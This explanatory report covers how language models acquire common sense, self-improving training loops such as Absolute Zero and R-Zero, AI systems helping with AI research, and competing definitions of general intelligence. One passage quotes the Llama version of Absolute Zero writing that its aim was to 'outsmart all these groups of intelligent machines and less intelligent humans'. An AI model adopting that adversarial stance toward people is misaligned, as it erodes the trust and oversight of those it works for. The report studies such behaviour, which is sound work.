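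In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the questions right, not far above guessing. Three years later, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on *WinoGrande*, their collection of about 44,000 similar questions, and the model scored 90% on Levesque's original set, close to the human level.

*Back to Square One* (Elazar et al., 2021) questioned whether such scores showed common sense. It gave credit only when a model answered both questions in a pair correctly, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. On this measure, the popular language models it tested without special training did no better than chance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2023) accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired the common sense it was supposed to detect. These models were tiny by today's standards, so newer tests matter more.

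### What newer tests show

*SimpleBench* is a set of trick questions about everyday situations. One asks how many ice cubes are still whole after a few minutes in a pan that is frying an egg, and includes arithmetic that distracts from the fact that ice melts. People averaged about 84%. The best model scored about 42% in late 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76% a year later.

Models have had more trouble with physical events shown in video. *IntPhys 2* (2025), from researchers at Meta, pairs videos of possible events with videos of impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The test resembles the one of infants' surprise that Gunning described. People scored nearly perfectly, while most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

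Text may be a poor source of this kind of knowledge. Earlier that year, Garrido and colleagues had trained a model called V-JEPA to predict missing parts of ordinary videos, without any text. It picked out the impossible event 98% of the time on an older and easier version of the test, and even a version trained on a single week of video did better than chance. People designed V-JEPA and chose its videos, but nobody told it that objects persist. This result is among the best evidence that a machine can teach itself this part of common sense from video, though V-JEPA also struggled with the harder videos.

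What models learn from text also depends on who wrote it. *Global PIQA* (2025) contains questions about everyday objects and practices in more than 100 languages, many of them about local foods and customs. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 points lower in some languages with little text online. One would expect this gap if models learn customs from text and can't work them out.

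A model may state a social fact correctly and still fail to apply it. *SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) describes a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps and walks to the till, unaware that the crisps have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that she did not know about the mould, but it was right only about half the time when asked whether she would pay or complain. Newer reasoning models did better but still showed a gap between the two kinds of question.

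Similar lapses occurred in practice. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's staff, who made up nearly all its customers. Newer models ran the shop better later that year, though people could still talk them into bad deals.

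Critics attribute high scores to memorised questions and verbal cues, and point out that small changes in wording can cause absurd mistakes. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The company Opper tried it on 53 models, and 42 advised walking. But more than a quarter of the 10,000 people surveyed for Opper also chose walking. Defenders can add that models keep improving on questions written after their training.

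Both sides have a point, because having common-sense knowledge is partly a separate question from using it. A model that advises walking to the car wash will usually explain, if asked, that the car has to be there to be washed. Like the robot waiter that pours wine into a cracked glass, it has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it. By late 2025, language models had acquired most of the common sense that people can put into words, at least in widely written languages. They were less reliable at using it and weak at physical intuition from video. All these tests predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, which probably make fewer of these mistakes.

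### Absolute Zero

A model with this background can set itself exercises, as AlphaZero did with chess. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes and solves its own programming problems, without any problems or answers from people. The training repeats five steps.

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a new one, usually a short program in the language Python and an input for it.
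2. An executor, which is ordinary software for running code, tries the program. It discards any program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives a different output the second time. Otherwise it records the output.
3. The system hides one part of the problem. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input is [1, 2, 3, 4] and the output is 6. The model may have to predict the output, or find an input that gives 6, for which [6] would do as well. In a third kind of problem, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description, and must write a program that also works on examples it has not seen.
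4. The model tries to solve the problem, and the executor checks its answers.
5. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A correct solution earns 1. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, the problem itself earns $1-s$, or nothing if all of them fail or all succeed.

For example, a problem solved in two of eight attempts scores 0.75. The model therefore gains most by setting problems it can only just solve.

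The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of the same size, which had learned from 57,000 problems that people had collected, averaged 48.6. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs.

This comparison slightly favours Absolute Zero, which started from a model specialised in code, while the earlier model started from a general one. Starting from the same general model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, so training on self-made problems worked almost as well as training on human ones.

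"Zero data" also leaves out nearly everything the model had learned beforehand. Zhao and colleagues mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were pretrained on as many as 18 trillion tokens, most of them from human writing and code. At one point, the conference abstract of *Absolute Zero* uses narrower wording and rules out only "external human or distillation data" (distillation means learning from another model's outputs), but this wording doesn't account for the pretraining either.

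The self-improvement loop could hardly start without human text. A network with random weights would almost never write valid Python, so it would have no problems to solve and no rewards to learn from. Cowsik and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiment without natural data by choosing a programming language in which every string runs. A pretrained model can also set useful problems without further training. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems, not to set them, the final score fell by just 1.4 points.

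Better starting models also gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while a weaker model from the Llama family improved by 3.2. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's prediction that a system learns faster the more it knows, but the models also differ in size, so knowledge may not be the only reason.

### Where the loop stalls

No executor can check an explanation of why a guest is annoyed. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without one. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share $p$ of the ten answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

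$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for repeating itself. Five matching answers earn the full reward of 1, and nine earn only 0.2. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers matched, and learns to give the majority answer.

A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds, but its score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. Models of every size eventually got worse, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, started to decline after the first round.

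Using GPT-4o as a reference, Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct majority answers fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds as the questions became harder. Huang told VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for this kind of self-improvement.

Wrong answers may be only part of the cause. In a second check, which used Gemini as the reference, the small model began to decline while about 71% of its majority answers were correct, and the larger one was still improving when 49% of its majority answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety and amplify their own biases when they train only on their own output. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because the rules of chess provided an outside check.

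Several successors bring in something from outside the loop. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't set problems beyond its own knowledge and tends to reinforce its own errors. Their model writes small simulated worlds as programs, each with a hint, and the reward is the difference between its scores with and without the hint. A world where the hint raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5, while an impossible or trivial one gives none. They found it critical to base these worlds on documents from a large pretraining collection, so the system still takes its ideas from human text. At 30 billion parameters, the model scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight tests than the best rival that used fixed practice worlds.

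*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop. Wang, Yang and colleagues' *V-Zero* (2026) uses about 9,000 unlabelled pictures as its outside material. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.9 to 51.9, more than the same model gained from human-labelled questions about the pictures, but a smaller model peaked after one round. In *RemoteZero* (2026), which works with satellite images, progress levelled off after six rounds but resumed when the researchers kept doubling the supply of queries. The paper therefore attributes the plateau to limited data, not to self-improvement itself.

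New material is no guarantee, though. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) reached their peak within about 50 training steps.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the judge from inside the loop. A judge that learned from its own verdicts would only become more confident in them, so the system uses pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. An answer assembled from smaller subproblems should beat one written in a single attempt. The model kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and another rival got worse after two.

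This is good evidence that the early plateau was not inevitable. But the judge began as an existing reward model, which already contained a lot of information about what makes a good answer, and breaking up a question does not always improve the answer. *MM-Zero* (2026), a system for visual reasoning that used no outside data after pretraining, also reports gains through five rounds. Even ten rounds is few for a process that is supposed to continue indefinitely.

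### Adding ability or bringing it out

Gains like these may be new abilities, or the training may only make a model more consistent at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They studied training on problems with checkable answers, the method that Absolute Zero also uses. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

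$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows how the ranking of two models can reverse.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has stopped trying the approach that sometimes solved problem B.

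Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. For 24 of the 25 hardest school problems the base model solved, the researchers found at least one valid chain of reasoning, so lucky guesses did not explain its success on those problems. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, whereas distillation from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

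In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one of the Qwen models with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out habits the model already had. They mostly failed to improve models from other families. Because Absolute Zero, R-Zero and most of their successors report their main results on Qwen models, some of their gains may also come from habits the models already had.

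*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when it was also made to think for longer. A thousand solutions are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. However, the solutions came from one of Google's Gemini models, so this was distillation and not self-improvement.

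Yue and colleagues have drawn two main replies. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed on every attempt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that base models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even when both had many attempts.

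The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds. AlphaZero's untrained network gives every legal move some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually play a perfect game, yet nobody concludes that self-play merely brought out an ability it already had. If a base model finds a solution once in a hundred attempts, training has made an existing ability reliable, but if it would need a trillion attempts, the ability is in practice new. Most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured are of the first kind, while *ProRL* suggests that longer training can produce some of the second.

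Self-taught programs can also produce training material for language models. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train programs on board games, then turned records of the programs' searches into written reasoning. A small Qwen model trained on these records won 45% of its matches in games it had not practised, up from 15%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The records gave the model new knowledge of games, but they contained no mathematics problems, so it probably already had the mathematical knowledge it used.

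### AI systems that do AI research

Developers now use language models to help build their successors, which is one form of self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the estimate.

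The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

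Outside checks are scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This was only two cases, and the models have since improved. Still, the companies' figures measure how much work AI does inside an organisation run by people, not how fast a system could improve on its own.

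These research systems acquired their common sense from human text, and the models they help to build learn from it too. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes this reliance on a finite stock of human writing as one of three limits on current systems. The others are that models learn inefficiently from small amounts of new text and that people can try only so many training methods. One of Yang's remedies is to have a model write extra pretraining text for itself from a fixed collection of human writing, which makes better use of that writing but still depends on it.

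### Whether the inheritance was necessary

The strongest self-improving systems so far all start from human knowledge, but this does not show that they had to. Human text is plentiful and cheap compared with robots or laboratories, so a company in a hurry has little reason to do without it. Nobody appears to have spent comparable resources on a broad system that starts without text. The first versions of AlphaGo learned from human games, but in 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached champion level without them.

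Go is a weaker precedent for learning customs and human psychology, which no rulebook contains. A system could learn these without text by watching and talking to people, but it would still be relying on human knowledge.

Models that learn from human text also learn human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at reproducing popular beliefs. Later models did much better, mainly because developers trained them further to give accurate answers.

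Common sense contains errors. In experiments around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball goes straight. A model that learns from human text may pick up this mistake, which a robot would soon correct by rolling a few balls.

Self-improvement removes an error inherited from human text only if something in the training loop can expose it. Running a program in Python exposes a false belief about what the program does. R-Zero relies on a majority vote instead, so if seven out of ten answers repeat the same misconception, it counts the misconception as correct and trains the model to repeat it more often.

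Attitudes from pretraining can also persist through self-training. While solving its own puzzles, the Llama version of Absolute Zero wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Nothing in the puzzles prompted this, so it probably came from the model's pretraining.

A system that starts without human text would avoid these faults, but it would develop its own, as KataGo did with surrounded groups in Go. Human writing contains many corrections as well as errors, and it records centuries of experiments that a self-taught system would have to repeat.

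## How the definition of general intelligence changes the answer

Suppose a system had taught itself mathematics and programming and could design better versions of itself, but had never learned that a dropped glass breaks. Two people could agree on everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Such disputes are common. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that an "AGI era" had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, an expert quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, replied that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim by.

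### The well-educated adult

Some definitions of general intelligence require common sense, so under them no AI could reach general intelligence without it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have developed from a century of test results, and weighted each at 10%. A system must score 100% to count as AGI.

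| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

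Common sense is one of five parts of general knowledge, along with science, social science, history and culture, and each part is worth 2%. The sample questions include what is likely to happen to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread. A system gets no partial credit, and earns the 2% only if it scores above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical tasks and above 80% on a set of everyday moral judgements, without using a search engine.

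A system that did everything else perfectly but had no common sense would therefore score 98% and fall short of AGI. It would probably score even lower, since other parts of the test also depend on common sense. One point for reading depends on puzzles like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, and two points for theory of mind depend on questions like the one about the shopper and the mouldy crisps. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could also be reasonable, but changing the weights would not help this system as long as AGI means a full score, because it would still lose points for common sense.

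The scores suggest that common sense was one of the easier requirements for models trained on text. GPT-4 got full marks for it, while even GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious obstacle to AGI. Lenat had expected common sense to be the harder of the two, and thought a machine with enough of it would go on to learn by itself. Full marks for GPT-4 look generous, though, given how far below people even later models scored on SimpleBench. Models newer than GPT-5 would probably get a higher total.

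*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition does not specify whether a system has to show an ability unprompted. This matters for common sense because the robot waiter with the cracked glass might pass if somebody asked it the right question.

The definition allows knowledge from any source. A system could learn about bottles by dropping them and earn the same 2% as one that had read about them. But it could not earn full marks for culture through such experiments, because the questions include who the president of the United States is and which word comes next in "White Christmas".

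Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research without people and produce much more advanced systems. They write that it could arrive before or after AGI. The imaginary system that knows nothing about glasses might therefore start rapid self-improvement and still not count as AGI.

### Work and profit

OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not mention common sense, but much paid work depends on it. Nurses, plumbers, shop assistants and managers deal with people who leave most of what they want unsaid. Even programmers must infer some unstated preferences, such as that people don't want meetings at 3 a.m. A system without such knowledge would almost certainly fail to meet the definition, however good it was at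 mathematics.

Because the definition uses the word "most", whether a system meets it depends partly on what work people pay for. If the economy changed so much that most of the value came from designing chips and proving theorems, the same system that fails today could qualify without improving.

A standard based only on profit gives nearly the opposite answer. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A system that only discovered drugs might meet that standard without common-sense knowledge such as how people use a doorknob. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the standard because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

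### A measure with no people in it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and robots alike. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter is the inventor of AIXI.) After comparing many psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They expressed this as

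$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of its expected total rewards across all environments in $E$, each weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit of program length therefore halves an environment's weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

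One example is a playground slide. In round $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest and earn $2^{-k}/16$, or climb and earn nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and earns $2^{-(k+1)}$. Climbing earns more than five times as much as resting over the two rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever. To do well, an agent must plan one step ahead, but it does not need to know what a slide is, because the words "rest" and "climb" are only labels for two signals.

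Legg and Hutter describe a learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and occasionally tries an action at random. It starts with no facts about any world, yet it ranks above the chess computer Deep Blue on their measure of intelligence, because Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest pattern outside chess.

Facts about human life get no special weight in this sum and count for very little. Suppose a simple game takes 10 bits to describe and a kitchen with people in it takes 1,000, which is surely far too few. An agent that raises its result in the game by a thousandth adds about a millionth to $\Upsilon$. Going from complete failure to complete success in the kitchen adds about $10^{-301}$. There are many possible kitchens, but the weights of all environments together cannot exceed 1, and the share left for more complex environments shrinks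 towards zero as complexity rises. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score especially well, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a system could be extremely intelligent without common-sense knowledge. AIXI, which has the highest possible score, starts with none. In a kitchen where its reward depended on keeping glasses intact, it would need to learn that they break, but Legg and Hutter would treat that as adapting to one environment among many. They also count the ability to learn quickly as intelligence, but attribute the ability to solve a hard problem immediately to experience, which includes most of what an adult knows about kitchens.

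The weights are easier to dispute than the general idea. As in Solomonoff induction, they depend on the choice of programming language, so a different language could give more weight to environments such as kitchens. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but Leike and Hutter later showed, in their work on bad priors, that it can matter a great deal even for AIXI.

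*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Without that principle, the weights given to different environments need another justification. Giving more weight to the environments where AI systems will be used would make facts about humans relevant again.

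Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's scores. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the definition is hard to turn into a practical test. The definition shows that intelligence without human common sense is a coherent idea, but an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a particular system has reached such intelligence.

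### Whether humans are general

Some critics object to calling any intelligence general, including our own. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible continuations.

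LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv developed this argument in a February 2026 paper. They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, thread a needle or imagine how a room would look from the other side. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They argue that both reasons are circular, because the tasks used to judge whether humans are general are themselves drawn from what humans do.

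Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but it has proved harder to program. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet an ordinary chess program beats him easily. People also cannot find their way by echoes as bats do. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, we overlook such limits because we judge ourselves by human standards.

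Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is an approximate Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

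Goldfeder and colleagues replied that humans have neither kind of generality. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and argue that even if they were, people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

This is a good answer to the point about Turing machines. A cheap laptop with enough extra memory could also run any program, including one that tries every possible solution in turn. Legg and Hutter had already noted that, for this reason, solving a problem in the very long run might take little intelligence. The 747 is better evidence for Hassabis's view, because people have learned to do many things that no hunter-gatherer needed, even if these are a small part of everything computable.

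The two sides mostly disagree about how to use a word. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both men thought language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it. (Much stronger models have appeared since.)

Their choice of words still affects whether general intelligence requires common sense. Hassabis defines generality by what a system can learn, so a system could be general before it knew anything about glasses. But he adds the condition that it must have enough data, so the facts would still have to come from somewhere. If LeCun is right, no system can reach general intelligence, with or without common sense, and we should ask a different question.

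### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of general intelligence that is achievable, internally consistent and measurable. In their view, a standard based on a well-educated adult is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general, and OpenAI's definition is too hard to measure because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition impossible to achieve, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem. That part of the objection is weak because the theorem weights all problems equally and Legg and Hutter do not, as they pointed out in 2007. A real machine's limited time and memory are a better reason to doubt that it could do well on every problem.

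One proposed replacement for the concept of general intelligence is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system with this intelligence can learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and can learn useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. The proposal does not specify who decides what is useful.

They also think AI systems should specialise, and write that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". A protein specialist may well need no common sense. But they concede that some broad models already send each question to specialised parts of the network, so a system can have specialised parts and still be broad.

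A measure of adaptation does not favour a learner that starts from nothing, partly because Goldfeder and colleagues still include every task people can do. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen and calming an upset guest are among those tasks, so a system that could never learn about kitchens or guests would fail. It would only have to learn about them quickly when it needed to.

Second, a system that already knows how the everyday world works will adapt to everyday tasks faster. Such knowledge counts against a system under Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, but not under a plain measure of speed. On speed alone, the people in Dubey and colleagues' video game experiment would get full credit for the advantage their everyday knowledge gave them.

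Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast learners to need generic knowledge. A system would get this knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which it learns by predicting missing parts of its data, so people don't have to label the data first. They also favour compact world models like Dreamer's. A robot could use such a model to foresee that a glass near the edge of a table might fall, even if it had never seen one fall in that room. Much of what they want a system to learn first would ordinarily be called common sense.

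LeCun has also quoted a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's views, which The Decoder gives as "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." When people don't know what to do, they usually draw on something else they do know. Someone who has never used a particular coffee machine, for example, will still look for a place to put the water. The saying is therefore a weaker argument against collecting knowledge than it sounds.

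### The case for a human yardstick

Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In one of his examples from 2019, people are very good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map but surprisingly bad at finding a long one, although the two problems look much alike. Human ancestors had far more reason to take short routes than long ones.

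In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet argued that no system is good at everything, so a measure of intelligence means little unless it specifies which tasks it covers. Human tasks are the only broad range of tasks we know how to set, understand and score. If a machine were brilliant at things people could neither recognise nor value, we could not test for it. He therefore recommended comparing AI with human intelligence, while controlling for the knowledge each starts with.

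Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a human baseline is useful early on but can become a ceiling. Programs that learn by self-play have overtaken people without imitating them, and a test limited to human tasks would miss some of what such programs can do. This is a sound objection to using *only* human tasks, but it does not show how to choose the others. Their own appeal to usefulness still depends on people, because at present people are the ones who find a task useful.

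There is also a practical case for including human facts if the test is meant to show whether a system could act sensibly among people. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The machine would have to guess that the mugs are probably in a cupboard, that a jar marked "tea" won't contain coffee, and that it should keep quiet if a baby is asleep. Skill at unfamiliar puzzles would not be enough for it to know which drawers people keep spoons in.

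But general intelligence is different from usefulness among people. Visitors from another planet who had built a ship and crossed interstellar space would not know, on the day they landed, what a doorknob is or why somebody apologises for spilling a drink. They would fail the coffee test and most of Hendrycks and colleagues' knowledge questions, but we would expect them to learn about doorknobs within a few days, and few people would deny that they were generally intelligent.

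Generally intelligent visitors from another planet would be a convincing counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires *human* common sense, but they wouldn't show that it requires no common sense at all. They must have learned about objects, causes and one another on their own planet, and would bring most of that knowledge with them.

### Bias in the tests

Judging machines by human standards can also lead to mistakes about whether they have common sense. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is overlooking a side issue that stops a model from showing an ability it has. Astra's lower scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that discards most of its reasoning may be an example. Similarly, a model might know that ice melts in a hot pan but get a question about it wrong because of distracting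 arithmetic.

The other mistake is "mechanistic chauvinism", or dismissing an ability because the machine does not work as a person does. A language model learns that glass is brittle without touching any. If it reliably predicts what will break, gives good advice and handles unfamiliar cases, its lack of physical experience is not enough to show that it lacks this knowledge.

Human tests can also make a machine look better than it is. Legg and Hutter warned that ordinary intelligence tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a collection of separate programs, each written for one type of question. A computer might be, and would then be almost useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to catch memorised answers, which should help but would not show whether a system uses its knowledge without being asked to.

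*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists the use of benchmarks made for humans among five habits that may hold back research on language models. But it is hard to test common sense without any reference to humans, because common sense is by definition knowledge that nearly every adult has. Researchers can still avoid assuming that a machine must acquire or use this knowledge the way a person would.

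### Three systems under four definitions

The table compares three imaginary systems, all excellent at mathematics, programming and improving their own designs. The first never acquires common sense. The second works it out from its own observations and experiments, without lessons or text. The third learns it from human writing. Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, so its entries describe a likely score.

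| Definition | Never acquires common sense | Works it out alone | Absorbs it from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult in every tested ability | No. It fails the common-sense questions, and only a full score counts. | Not yet. It can learn that bottles break, but it must get history, culture and English from people. | Possibly. The source of its knowledge doesn't matter, but it must also pass the other tests, including long-term memory. |
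| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Almost certainly not, while so much paid work involves people and everyday objects. | Possibly, after it has learned the language and customs of each job from people. | Possibly, if it can work without supervision and act on what it has read. |
| Achieves goals across all computable environments, with simple ones weighted most | Potentially a very high score, because environments like ours have almost no weight. | Probably a high score, because it has shown that it can learn from experience. | Uncertain. Its reading adds almost nothing, so the score depends on how well it learns in unfamiliar environments. |
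| Learns to outdo people at any human task, and at useful tasks beyond them, with speed as the measure | No, if it is unable to learn common sense. Yes, if it merely hasn't needed to and could learn it quickly. | Yes, if it now learns new tasks fast enough, even if its first lessons took a long time. | Yes, if its reading lets it learn fast enough, though reading may help less with physical tasks. |
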